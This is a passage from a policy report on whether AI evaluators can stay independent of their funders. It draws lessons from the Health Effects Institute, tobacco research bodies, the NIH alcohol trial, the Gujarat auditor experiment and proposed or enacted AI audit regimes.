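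A written agreement protected the participants' privacy. Krewski's team worked on a secure computer system and had to return or destroy the original records afterwards. Dockery and his colleagues answered questions about their data and could publish comments on the results, but took no part in the reanalysis. HEI presented the plan for public comment in April 1998, before the team had finished its work.

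The team began by auditing random samples of 250 questionnaires and 250 death certificates from each study, and then repeated the original calculations.

| | Harvard Six Cities Study | ACS study |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with fine-particle data | 6 | 50 |
| Gap in fine particles between most and least polluted city (micrograms per cubic metre) | 18.6 | 24.5 |
| Extra deaths across that gap, original study | 26% | 17% |
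| Extra deaths across that gap, reanalysis | 28% | 18% |
| Main error found in the audit | A programming fault lost about 1% of the follow-up time | Programming faults left out 5,421 deaths of women |

The errors made no material difference. The audit also had gaps, because the ACS had destroyed its paper questionnaires after microfilming them and nobody had kept the raw pollution data. To replace the missing pollution data, Krewski's team built a new set of figures from historical records, which gave essentially the same results.

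Next, the team tested whether other factors could explain the findings. It added personal details that the original authors had not used, such as physical activity and marital status, and facts about each city, such as incomes, hospital beds and water hardness. Most of these changed little. But the link between fine particles and death weakened when the team accounted for sulphur dioxide, population change, or the similarity of neighbouring cities. In the Six Cities data, it also weakened substantially when the team allowed for the decline in pollution during the study. The link was stronger among people who had not finished high school.

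Krewski's team concluded that more than one pollutant in city air might be responsible for the deaths. A review panel that had not supervised the work agreed, and added that the correction for neighbouring cities might have gone too far and that no single study of this type could prove that pollution caused the deaths. The results confirmed the original calculations but gave critics a serious argument about sulphur dioxide.

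### Who accepted the result

The trucking industry was suing to overturn the EPA's limits when the report appeared in July 2000, yet the trade publication Truckinginfo covered it under the headline *New Diesel Research Said to Vindicate EPA*. In February 2001 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the limits, according to DieselNet's *EPA ozone and PM2.5 standards upheld by the US Supreme Court* (2001). That ruling does not show that anyone accepted the science, because the case was about whether the EPA had acted constitutionally and whether it should have considered costs.

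The sponsors' behaviour is better evidence. The carmakers kept paying HEI after it confirmed findings that would cost them money, and HEI's 2025 report lists the American Petroleum Institute as a supporter. Companies may pay partly to have a say in the research plan, so their money doesn't prove they agree with every result. But they would have had little reason to stay if they had thought the reanalysis was rigged. HEI later published a longer follow-up of the ACS participants, which again found the risk, according to DieselNet's *New HEI study confirms health risks from particle pollution* (2009).

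HEI's findings have also disappointed people who wanted tighter ozone limits. In one experiment, its investigators had nearly 90 older adults breathe ozone and found no convincing effect on their hearts.

The reanalysis never satisfied some critics. In his Fox News column *The EPA's Secret Science*, Steven Milloy complained that it came three years after the EPA had finalized its limits, and that the EPA had let only HEI, which it funded, see the data. He was right about the delay, although HEI had timed the work for the EPA's next review of the limits. In making the second complaint, he did not mention that carmakers provided half of HEI's budget or that critics sat on its panels. Still, the records stayed closed to everyone else, and critics kept making the charge of "secret science" after the reanalysis. In January 2021 the EPA issued a rule that would have given less weight to studies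 with confidential data, but a court threw it out a month later.

AI evaluators have the same difficulty because much of their evidence is also confidential. HEI's experience suggests that a trusted intermediary can satisfy people who doubt the numbers, but not people who object to accepting numbers they can't check themselves.

### Later doubts about HEI

Reviewers at the Health Effects Institute (HEI) do make mistakes. In 2000, HEI published a study of particle pollution and daily deaths in the 90 largest US cities, and its president cited the study's consistent results in testimony to the Senate. Two years later, the Johns Hopkins University team that ran the study discovered that the default settings of its statistical software had inflated the estimates. The estimated rise in deaths for each additional 10 micrograms of particles per cubic metre fell from 0.41% to 0.27%. HEI's review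 committee had missed the problem, but HEI published the corrected analyses even though they weakened evidence that the EPA wanted to use.

The Health Effects Institute (HEI) has sometimes followed its rule against policy positions loosely. When the EPA tightened its limit on fine particles in February 2024, HEI announced that "robust scientific evidence" supported the new standard. HEI could reply that it was describing the evidence, not endorsing the decision, but a carmaker or a member of Congress who opposed the standard would probably have missed the distinction. The 2025 report likewise describes the study of newborns as adding to the evidence "in support of" exhaust regulations.

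Sponsors may also be closer to the work than HEI's description suggests. HEI Energy states that sponsors don't select, oversee or evaluate the research it funds. But the reviewers of the energy programme's work acknowledged in the 2025 report include employees of ExxonMobil, the American Petroleum Institute and the EPA, all listed there as sponsors or supporters. These employees may have commented on literature reviews rather than funded studies, and they were a small minority of the reviewers, most of whom were academics. HEI could settle the question by publishing who reviewed what.

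### When one sponsor pays less

HEI's balance depends on both industry and government continuing to fund it. In 2011, the EPA awarded it $25 million over five years, according to EPOnline's *EPA Awards $25M to Support HEI Research on Air Quality* (2011). The agency gave the same amount for 2015 to 2020, according to EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute*, and for 2020 to 2025, according to EPA's *Health Effects Institute (2020-2025)*. The current grant, from September 2025 to August 2030, is for $15 million, according to HigherGov, a service that republishes federal award records.

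HEI's accounts for the years to June 2024 and June 2025 show how the mix has changed:

| Source of revenue | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| EPA grants for the main air pollution programme | $4.30 million | $2.22 million |
| Industry contributions | $5.27 million | $5.25 million |
| EPA contracts for energy research | $2.38 million | $5.14 million |
| Everything else | $1.01 million | $0.64 million |
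| Total | $12.97 million | $13.25 million |

EPA grants fell from 45% to 30% of the combined total of grants and industry contributions. Part of the fall is probably due to timing, because the old grant expired in March 2025 and the new one didn't begin for another five months. But even at the new rate of $3 million a year, the EPA would supply only about 36% if industry kept paying the same amount. The industry figure may include oil companies' payments for energy research, so these percentages only roughly show the balance in the main programme.

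The EPA's total contribution rose because its energy contracts more than doubled, but the government's side of the partnership became much weaker in the programme that studies vehicle exhaust, where the carmakers' interests are greatest. HEI has also spent more than it received for two years running, and its net assets fell from $10.6 million to $5.9 million.

The agency's own budget is uncertain. EPA's *FY 2026 Budget Overview* (2025) requested $4.16 billion, a 54% cut. Congress approved far more, but in June 2026 the House Appropriations Committee (2026) proposed a budget 20% below the 2026 level. HEI has some protection because the government has already committed the full $15 million, but agencies can terminate grants early.

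A change in what the EPA wants could damage HEI more than a cut in its funding. HEI's founders assumed that the regulator would push for evidence of harm and the companies for evidence of safety. In January, Feldscher (2026) reported in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* that the agency would stop calculating the economic value of better health when it set pollution limits. The agency has also closed the laboratory where volunteers breathed polluted air under medical supervision, according to E&E News' *RFK Jr. wants more air pollution research*. The award record for HEI's new grant lists "protecting and bringing back American auto jobs" as one of three government goals that the money serves.

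None of this shows that the EPA has interfered with HEI's research. But if the agency came to hope for the same findings as the carmakers, neither sponsor would offset the other's influence, even if each paid half.

### The tobacco industry's research bodies

The tobacco companies at first funded research with no other funder to balance their influence. In January 1954, soon after experiments in which cigarette tar gave mice tumours, they published a statement in more than 400 American newspapers promising to fund research on smoking and health under "a scientist of unimpeachable integrity", with advice from scientists who had no interest in the industry. The body they set up took the name Council for Tobacco Research in 1964 and gave out roughly $300 million over four decades.

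On paper, the council resembled HEI. Outside scientists sat on its advisory board and judged proposals, and many of its grantees were respected researchers who published their findings. When Cummings and colleagues surveyed the grantees for the *American Journal of Public Health* in 1991, most said that smoking was addictive and caused fatal diseases. Funding them posed little risk to the industry because so many of the grants went to general questions about cancer, heredity and other subjects that did not test whether cigarettes caused disease. The companies could then cite this spending and say that scientists were still investigating.

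When the companies wanted research that was more useful to them, they bypassed the advisory board. Their lawyers selected "special projects" that might produce evidence or expert witnesses for court cases, and the council paid for them. In 2006, federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the companies had deceived the public about smoking for decades and had used the council to do it.

Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard founded the Center for Indoor Air Research in 1988, when governments were starting to restrict smoking in public places. *Industry-Funded Research and Conflict of Interest* (Barnes and Bero, 1996) found that the center funded some projects after review by scientists and others after review by tobacco executives. The projects that executives reviewed were more likely to concern tobacco smoke, support the industry's position and be used in its arguments against smoking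 bans. Barnes and Bero suggested that the projects that scientists reviewed gave the center respectability and drew attention to other indoor pollutants.

Both tobacco research bodies had a reputable process and a private way around it, and everyone who knew about the private route wanted it. The companies agreed to close both bodies in their 1998 settlement with the states. At the Health Effects Institute, by contrast, a carmaker that arranged its own special projects would have had to hide them from the EPA, which paid half the institute's costs and had agreed to its board.

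Anyone who interviewed the council's grantees would have found honest scientists whom nobody had told what to write. The bias was visible mainly in the full list of grants, which is also where to look for bias in an AI donor's choices.

### The alcohol trial

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) planned a ten-year trial to test whether a daily alcoholic drink protects the heart. About 7,800 people aged 50 or over would either have one drink a day or abstain. The trial would cost about $100 million, and five companies, including Anheuser-Busch InBev and Heineken, pledged $67.7 million of it.

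NIH had a firewall between donors and investigators. The companies would give their money to the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health, a separate charity that Congress had created to accept private gifts, and the foundation would pass it on. NIH's rules also barred its staff from soliciting donations. The donors would have no contact with the investigators and no say in the study's design.

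In March 2018, Roni Caryn Rabin reported in *The New York Times* that officials at NIH's alcohol institute and scientists, including the trial's future leader, had met industry executives in 2013 and 2014 to ask for support, presenting the trial as a chance to show that moderate drinking was safe and healthy. NIH suspended enrolment in May and asked outside advisers to investigate. The advisers found that staff had courted the industry, concealed this from colleagues, and steered the project towards the scientist they favoured. NIH ended the trial in June, after only about 100 people had enrolled.

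The advisers also criticised the design of the trial, which was too small and too short to detect an increase in cancer, one of the main harms of drinking. It might therefore have found a benefit for the heart and missed harm elsewhere. The companies may never have asked for such a design, because the people seeking their money already knew what results the companies would want.

The firewall took effect after the companies had agreed to pay, but the damage occurred earlier, while researchers and officials were still shaping the trial and looking for a sponsor. Government money from NIH didn't help, because the officials who managed it wanted the trial to go ahead as much as the companies did.

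An AI evaluator applying for a grant could make the same mistake by describing a proposed test to the funder as a way to demonstrate the need for regulation. Transluce's rule against editorial control by funders would not cover that conversation. A journalist who obtained the pitch would have good reason to doubt the test, even if the donor never saw a draft. Evaluators could guard against this by publishing their successful grant applications.

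### A donor with no opposed sponsor

Donors to AI safety mostly support evaluators who share their view that AI is dangerous, and no opposing sponsor pays half the budget, as one does at HEI. Some of HEI's protections would still work with a single donor, who can pay for separate selection and review, require publication of every result, and forbid the evaluator from taking policy positions.

HEI's board has authority because opposing parties agree on it, and the donor can't reproduce that agreement. If Coefficient Giving and Longview both approved an evaluator's board, a sceptic would learn very little, because the two tend to support the same organisations. A contribution from an AI company wouldn't create the right balance either. Good Ventures reportedly holds a large stake in Anthropic, so a partnership between them could resemble the alcohol trial, with both funders having an interest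 in reassuring findings about Anthropic's models.

HEI's programme on global air pollution lists four supporters, none of them a carmaker or oil company: the Clean Air Fund, UNICEF, the World Bank and Coefficient Giving. The Clean Air Fund is a philanthropic organisation that also supports campaigns for cleaner air, so it closely resembles a donor that funds both AI evaluators and advocates. In 2025 the programme's reviewers included nobody from industry, but they did include staff of the Clean Air Fund and of the NCD Alliance, a health advocacy network that helped publish HEI's main report on global air pollution.

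That report attributes about one in eight deaths worldwide to air pollution. Nothing suggests the estimate is wrong, and it rests on data from a large academic institute. But an oil company that doubted it would have had no voice on the board and no colleague among the reviewers. Readers who trust the figure because HEI published it are relying on a reputation HEI earned with different sponsors.

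The Six Cities reanalysis is the most useful model for a lone donor because it relied more on people with opposing views than on funders with opposing interests. Moolgavkar, Vedal and Lipfert were not sponsors, but they influenced what the reanalysis checked because HEI invited them and gave them a formal role. An AI evaluator could similarly let known critics propose checks on a disputed finding, have a team with no declared side carry them out on the confidential records, and publish the critics' comments with the results.

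Opponents would have to recognise the critics as their own. If the donor picked them, it could choose mild ones, so it would do better to let AI companies, sceptics of AI regulation and campaigners each nominate some. The company that owned the records would also have to let the team see them, as Harvard and the American Cancer Society did under heavy political pressure.

Such a reanalysis would be slow. HEI took more than three years from the Harvard dean's letter to the final report, and an AI model would be long out of date by then. Evaluators could reserve reanalysis for methods they use repeatedly, such as estimating whether a model helps novices make a weapon, and apply the lessons to the next model.

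## What changes when neither the company nor a donor picks and pays the evaluator?

When researchers in the Indian state of Gujarat stopped factories from choosing and paying their own pollution auditors, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. This is the best evidence that evaluators report more honestly when a third body chooses and pays them. Two proposals for AI would have a clearinghouse or a pooled fund choose and pay evaluators, but the laws that California passed in September 2026 still let AI companies do both. The proposals and the laws mainly address the influence of AI companies, so a donor who also funds advocacy could often keep supporting the same evaluators.

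### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to send the state's pollution regulator an annual audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons of the year and measure the pollutants in its wastewater and boiler smoke. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for inaccurate reports. But a plant could buy a report for $200 to $300, while taking the measurements at a typical textile plant cost about $800, so some auditors were evidently not taking them.

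Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a reform with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
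2. A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee of about $900 per audit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers' readings. The most accurate half received about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

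The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the engineers made surprise visits to a sample of plants in both groups, which let the researchers compare the two sets of readings.

| Share of readings | Plants that hired their auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Within the legal limit, according to engineers | 56% | 62% |
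| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |
| Airborne particles just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Airborne particles just under the limit, according to engineers | 19% | 14% |

Under the reform, the gap between the auditors' and the engineers' readings fell by 81%. The particle readings show that auditors had been cheating by reporting most plants as passing narrowly, presumably because a narrow pass was less likely than a spotless result to attract the regulator's attention. The reform reduced this pattern but did not end it.

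The same audit firms behaved differently under the two systems. Nine firms worked under both in the first year, and 15 did in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm only with itself and found that it was still 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant the researchers had assigned to it. The reform therefore didn't depend on attracting more honest auditors.

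About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with assigned auditors than at the others. Part of this difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers reduce the effect of the most extreme readings. Almost all of the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of plants' readings within the pollution limit barely changed.

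The regulator's enforcement habits probably explain why. It threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in over 70% of cases where the plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where the plant exceeded it by less than half. Accurate reports changed behaviour where the regulator was ready to act on them. This supports campaigners who argue that a dangerous AI test result matters only if somebody has to respond to it.

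### What the experiment can't show about donors

In Gujarat, auditors had an interest in pleasing the plants that paid them, which biased them towards leniency. A philanthropist who campaigns for AI regulation is not being tested and has more reason to welcome an alarming result. The Gujarat researchers raised the money for the central pool themselves, and neither they nor their funders had an obvious reason to want a particular plant to pass or fail. If a campaigning donor funded the pool, every evaluator would depend on that donor, so assigning evaluators at random would not remove the donor's influence.

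The experiment also can't show which part of the reform mattered most, since the plants received all four parts together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without spot checks, auditors could take a higher fee without reporting more accurately. Spot checks would be a weak deterrent without random assignment, because an auditor known for leniency would still find customers. The pollution that auditors reported rose sharply at the start of the second year, when the bonus for accuracy began, which is some evidence that the bonus helped. But the researchers introduced it at every reformed plant at once, so something else that changed at the same time might explain the rise.

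Auditors in Gujarat made few of the choices through which funders can influence research without fraud, because the state had already set the pollutants to measure, their limits and the report's format. AI evaluators make most of these decisions themselves. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build AI tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know, and notes that people disagree about which risks matter most.

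Spot checks would still be useful in AI. A second evaluator could repeat a random fifth of the tests on the same version of a model, which would expose invented scores and unusually favourable settings. A judgement that a company's safeguards were inadequate would be much harder to check. If the second evaluator had the same donors and beliefs as the first, its agreement would reassure very few sceptics.

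Random assignment also needs enough evaluators to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms at work in the study's first year, while the AI Evaluator Forum has twelve members with different specialities. Only two or three evaluators might be qualified to test whether a model helps people make biological weapons. Evaluators also need time to learn how an AI company works, and a new draw every year would waste much of that effort. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complicated audits, such as those of company accounts, and the same reasoning applies to evaluators who work inside AI companies.

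### Who would choose, and who would pay

The main arrangements for AI differ in how much of the Gujarat reform they adopt. The table also includes two existing institutions: the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US listed companies, and a government institute that tests AI systems itself.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Who can end the funding | New risk of capture |
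|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal clearinghouse (proposed) | The clearinghouse | AI companies that opt in | Companies that leave, or Congress | The governing party could influence assignments |
| Pooled assessment fund (proposed) | The fund | AI companies, possibly with donors | Companies that stop contributing | The largest contributors could influence who qualifies |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Normally the company | Normally the company | The company | Auditors could compete by being lenient |
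| EU scoring of evaluators (in preparation) | Not settled by the scores | Not settled by the scores | Whoever pays | Established evaluators could shape the criteria in their own favour |
| PCAOB | The company under audit | The company pays its auditor, and a levy pays the PCAOB | The company can change auditors, and Congress can end the levy | The audit industry or the government could weaken the regulator |
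| Government institute | The government | Taxpayers | Ministers and the legislature | Ministers could favour findings that suit their policy |

### The clearinghouse and the pooled fund

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) comes closest to the Gujarat reform. The federation, a US science policy nonprofit, wants a federal clearinghouse to accredit AI auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from AI companies that opt in, and assign auditors to audits as a neutral intermediary. The aim is to prevent conflicts of interest between model developers and their auditors.

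Accreditation would stop a company from hiring an unqualified friend, but it would give power to whoever writes the standards. Standards that suit a large cybersecurity firm, such as requiring years of audited accounts, could exclude a small nonprofit that is better at detecting deceptive models. Businesses that already sell assessments also have an interest in the standards. In November, Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who would audit the AI auditors under a White House agreement with a role for independent assessments. Schellman sells accredited AI assessments, so it would probably gain if the government required accreditation.

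"Neutral" assignment could also take several forms. If officials choose among accredited auditors, a president who wants reassuring results could press them to favour lenient ones. A lottery among all qualified auditors would leave less room for this. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions will make federal agencies less independent of political influence, so it wants private auditors to do the technical work under government oversight. That would keep officials away from the tests, but the clearinghouse would still decide which auditors get the work.

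The proposal's main weakness is that the fee is opt-in. A company that expects an embarrassing audit could stay out, and the companies that joined could threaten to leave. In Gujarat, about 30% of the plants didn't submit an audit in a given year, even though they risked closure, at least on paper. An AI company that can lawfully decline would have even less reason to accept an auditor it didn't choose.

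*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a private version. AI companies would pay into a common fund, perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, including data centres and chips. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and use it to choose and pay the assessors. This is an intermediary fund, a body with its own board that takes money from several sources and decides alone which evaluators receive it.

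At mid-2025 spending levels, each leading company would have paid roughly $10 million to $50 million, which Koivula and Tlaie compare to the audit fees of large listed companies. Five companies paying $30 million each would supply $150 million, about twice the commitments that METR announced in August 2026. A fund of that size could make evaluators much less dependent on donors. But its income would fall if companies cut their investment in AI, so evaluators' funding would still depend on the industry's spending.

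A pool makes one company's money less important to any one evaluator, but how much less depends on the number of contributors. If four companies paid $50 million, $30 million, $10 million and $10 million, the largest would supply half the budget. The fund's managers might then hesitate to assign that company its harshest critic. Koivula and Tlaie also suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could bring together the founding members and provide the first money. The companies under assessment would therefore have influence while the fund was choosing its board and deciding who counts as independent.

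Their other safeguards address some of these problems. Evaluators would change companies after a set period, have a protected way to report interference, and meet eligibility rules that industry, academics and nonprofits helped write. The fund could also penalise companies that retaliate. That threat would be weak against a company that could stop paying, so a law making payments compulsory would strengthen the rest of the plan.

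Koivula and Tlaie would let philanthropists contribute as well. Suppose Coefficient Giving, which also funds AI advocacy, supplied $20 million of a $100 million fund and had no seat on its board. An evaluator would have little to gain from pleasing Coefficient Giving, which could neither choose the evaluator nor cut off its funding alone. But Coefficient Giving could still give the same evaluator a large grant directly, which would bring back the conflict of interest. The fund could prevent this by limiting how much its evaluators accept from any donor that also pays for AI advocacy.

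The board's membership would matter at least as much as the donor's share. Koivula was a fellow at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, and Tlaie was a fellow at SaferAI, which might want money from such a fund. Their jobs don't make the plan a bad one, but if people with similar jobs ran the fund, a critic could fairly say that the shared funder still had influence, only less directly. The Health Effects Institute avoided this problem by having opposing sponsors approve its board.

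### What the American audit regulator does with its levy

In accounting, US listed companies already pay a compulsory annual fee, based on their market value, to support the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The fee is required by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed. The PCAOB decides who may audit these companies, and it investigates and fines auditors. A company can't withhold the fee if it dislikes a PCAOB investigation.

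However, the levy doesn't pay for the audits. Each company still chooses and pays its auditor. Sarbanes-Oxley kept that arrangement and added a publicly supervised body to inspect the auditors. Congress didn't adopt compulsory rotation of auditors, though three former SEC chairmen had testified in favour of it. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no audit market in which the audited party didn't hire the auditor directly. So the PCAOB is a precedent for making an industry pay for oversight, but not for neutral assignment of auditors.

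Congress could copy the levy for AI and use the money to spot-check evaluators that companies had hired, which is closer to what the PCAOB does, or to pay the evaluators themselves. Paying evaluators directly would do more to free them from both companies and donors, because they would no longer need either for their basic income. Spot checks would also cover evaluators with philanthropic money, and could catch claims that exaggerate danger as well as claims that exaggerate safety if the checkers looked for both.

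A levy makes the regulator depend on politicians instead. The SEC appoints the PCAOB's board and approves its budget, and Congress could abolish the levy. An AI levy would have the same weakness. It would still have an advantage over a voluntary fee, because changing it would require a public decision that opponents could contest, whereas a company can easily leave a voluntary scheme.

### California's market for auditors

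California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. SB 813 sets up a voluntary system in which the Government Operations Agency can designate qualified AI auditors as "independent verification organizations". The agency has until January 2028 to write the rules. According to the bill text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), companies don't have to hire one of these organisations, and those that do may pay market rates as long as the payment doesn't depend on the results.

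Fathom, which the Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2026) lists as the source of the bill, argues in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that governments should set safety standards and licensed organisations should compete to check whether AI systems meet them. Companies would opt in because passing would earn them trust and more legal certainty. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have created a state commission to publish standards for these assessments. The final law leaves that work to the agency, which must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from rival AI companies.

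Competition is a risky way to get honest audits when the audited company is the customer. Under Gujarat's ordinary system, qualified auditors competed for work and could lose their certificates, yet their reports were wrong nearly a third of the time. Frontier AI differs in that it has few evaluators, their work attracts attention, and a scandal could ruin an evaluator's reputation. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors in concentrated markets have more reason to protect their reputations, but add that recent American experience suggests this isn't enough without regulation.

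Weak demand could make the problem worse. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* reports that panellists at an event said AI companies didn't yet have a strong appetite for independent assessments. An auditor with only two or three customers can't easily afford to lose one. A company might also value a favourable audit mainly as protection in court, because SB 813 makes audits relevant but not conclusive evidence in lawsuits over harm from AI. CDT has warned that a badly built system of assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

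AB 1405 is stricter in some respects. From January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out an audit of the controls an AI company needs to comply with California law without first registering with the state. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) includes several rules that AEF-1's checklist lacks:

| Situation | What AB 1405 requires |
|---|---|
| An auditor is in talks about a job with the company | The auditor can't take part in the audit |
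| An auditor worked for the company in the past 12 months | The auditor can't work on the audit if the old job had a significant role in its subject |
| An audit firm would have to assess its own work | The firm can't do the audit |
| An employee reports the audit firm's misconduct | The firm can't retaliate |

The first rule would have kept the METR evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic out of any audit the law covers, although METR's voluntary review of Anthropic may not be that kind of audit. The rule also stops applying when the audit ends. An early version of the bill would have banned auditors from taking a job with the company for the next 12 months, but the final law lets them start the following day, so an auditor who hopes for an offer can wait until after the audit to discuss it.

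AB 1405 explicitly allows a company to pay its auditor, and registration fees can't replace that payment because they will fund only the registry. The auditor has to give its report to the company, but the law doesn't require either of them to publish it. Outsiders may therefore know who did an audit but not what the auditor found.

Both laws have wording that might apply to donors. AB 1405 bars an auditor from auditing a company if the auditor has a financial "or other interest or relationship" that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity or its independence from the company. A major donor's campaign against that company could qualify. SB 813 requires designated organisations to report each year on changes to the funding sources that are relevant to their conflicts of interest. As with AEF-1, somebody has to decide what is relevant. The Government Operations Agency could settle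 this in its rules by naming shared funders as an example.

Donors also help shape these laws. Omidyar Network (2026), which makes grants and investments with money from eBay's founder, wrote to AB 1405's author in June to support both bills. The letter was public, and sending it was not improper. But a donor that funded evaluators and also lobbied for laws that create work for them would have the same double role as one that funds evaluators and campaigns for AI regulation.

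### The EU's independence scores

The European Union is trying to define independence without creating a new fund. Its AI Act requires companies to evaluate the most capable general-purpose models, and the accompanying code of practice describes when outsiders should take part. Fortune (2026) reported that companies that follow the code must also give outside evaluators free access to these models. This access is less of a favour than the free tokens METR receives, because the companies owe it to evaluators as a group, but they may still be able to choose which evaluators benefit.

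In June 2026, the European Commission's *Call for participants* invited experts to discuss what qualifications and independence outside evaluators should have. People from 19 organisations met online in July. The Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, describes a plan to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Under the plan, an independent evaluator should be free of the AI company's managerial, financial or operational influence. The participants liked the plan overall but raised concerns, and suggested criteria for scoring financial and management independence. The Commission's AI Office says that its views may change.

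A score can record differences that a pass would hide. An evaluator that gets 5% of its income from the company under test and one that gets 60% might both comply with a ban on control, but they shouldn't receive the same score. Scores would also give evaluators that already meet the minimum a reason to improve. Separate scores for technical skill and independence would be more useful than a single total, because they would show which of the two an evaluator lacked, while in a total excellent skill could make up for poor independence.

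The Commission's definition covers the company's influence but not the donor's. An evaluator that gets no income from AI companies but has one large donor that campaigns for regulation might get a perfect score for independence. The AI Office could fix this by adding a third score for the evaluator's dependence on any funder that has a stake in the findings or in AI policy.

The AI Office also has conflicts of interest. It chose the workshop's participants partly for their experience of evaluating models, so some of them probably expect to be scored under the system they discussed. It also pays METR for technical assistance. If it later scored METR, it would be judging the independence of one of its own suppliers, and METR would have a reason not to displease a customer. An outside panel could score evaluators that have contracts with the AI Office.

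### Government evaluators

A government can avoid private donors by employing the evaluators itself. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so taxpayers pay for its tests and no philanthropist can threaten its budget. Its staff can still hold strong beliefs about AI or hope to work for an AI company, but they have no financial reason to exaggerate in support of a donor's campaign.

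The institute depends on ministers instead. They can change its budget, leadership and priorities, and they want AI companies to invest in Britain. In February 2025 the government renamed the institute, which had been called the AI Safety Institute, and gave it a stronger focus on security and crime. Ministers may have had good reasons, but the change shows that a government, much like a donor, can redirect what an evaluator studies without changing any of its results.

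A government's bias is also harder to predict than a company's. Ministers who have just signed an agreement with an AI company might want reassuring findings about its models, while ministers who want new powers over the industry might prefer alarming ones. A government institute could face the opposite pressure after an election. When a funder backs both evaluators and advocacy, critics know what it campaigns for.

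Secrecy makes political influence harder to detect. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported criticism that US agencies had revealed very little about how they test the safety of frontier models. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had sued for the details. In September, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the government had given the group 132 pages of records but that the framework was still largely unknown. Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, describes the framework as a way of deciding which frontier models companies can release.

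The lawsuit isn't evidence that officials have changed a finding for political reasons, but outsiders who don't know the tests can't tell whether the government treats a friendly company more gently than a hostile one. A government has good reasons to hide the details of a test for biological weapons, but fewer to hide who approved the report or whether a minister saw it first. Publishing those facts would let outsiders watch for interference without helping anyone build a weapon.

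Governments can also fund evaluators they don't employ, as the UK AI Security Institute has done with METR. If a legislature approved such grants for five years and left the choice of recipients to an expert board, a minister would find it hard to punish an evaluator for one unwelcome report. Two governments could go further by having their own institutes, which answer to different ministers, test the same model separately. Outsiders would then know to look more closely wherever the institutes disagreed.

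## Which separation between funder and evaluator deals with which problem?

Most of the arrangements in the previous section need a new law or the consent of AI companies. Donors and evaluators could adopt other separations now, but each deals with only some of the problems. Capping any one donor's share of an evaluator's funding and making longer grants reduce the evaluator's fear of losing money. Registering methods before testing and letting critics choose reviewers make it harder to slant a finding, while a ban on lobbying mainly addresses mistrust. The hardest problem is a donor's influence over which questions evaluators study. Experience in nonprofit journalism suggests that donors with causes have the most effect on this choice.

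### Journalism funded by donors with causes

Nonprofit newsrooms are the closest precedent, because many of them depend on grants from foundations that also campaign on the subjects they cover. *Journalism and Philanthropy* (2023), from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, includes a survey of 129 American foundations and other funders of journalism. It found that 57% had paid for news on issues where they were also trying to change policy or the public's views or behaviour. Only 12% had any written rules about their own part in decisions on content.

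NORC also asked newsrooms whether their relationship with a funder had ever influenced coverage, even without an explicit conversation. NORC's *Nonprofit Journalism Organizations* (2023) gives the answers of 293 of them:

| What newsrooms reported | Share |
|---|---|
| They covered an issue more because they knew it interested a funder | 19% |
| They avoided an issue that might conflict with a funder's other activities | 1% |
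| They never considered funders' interests when making decisions | 75% |
| Funders never saw the work they paid for before publication | 93% |
| A foundation had offered to pay for a specific investigation or series | 36% |
| They accepted such an offer (asked only of those that had received one) | 69% |

The gap between 19% and 1% suggests that donors influence coverage mainly by drawing attention to a subject, and rarely by suppressing stories. Part of the gap may also exist because editors are more willing to admit giving a subject extra coverage than avoiding one. The newsrooms were describing their own conduct, and NORC didn't draw a random sample, so the real figures could be higher.

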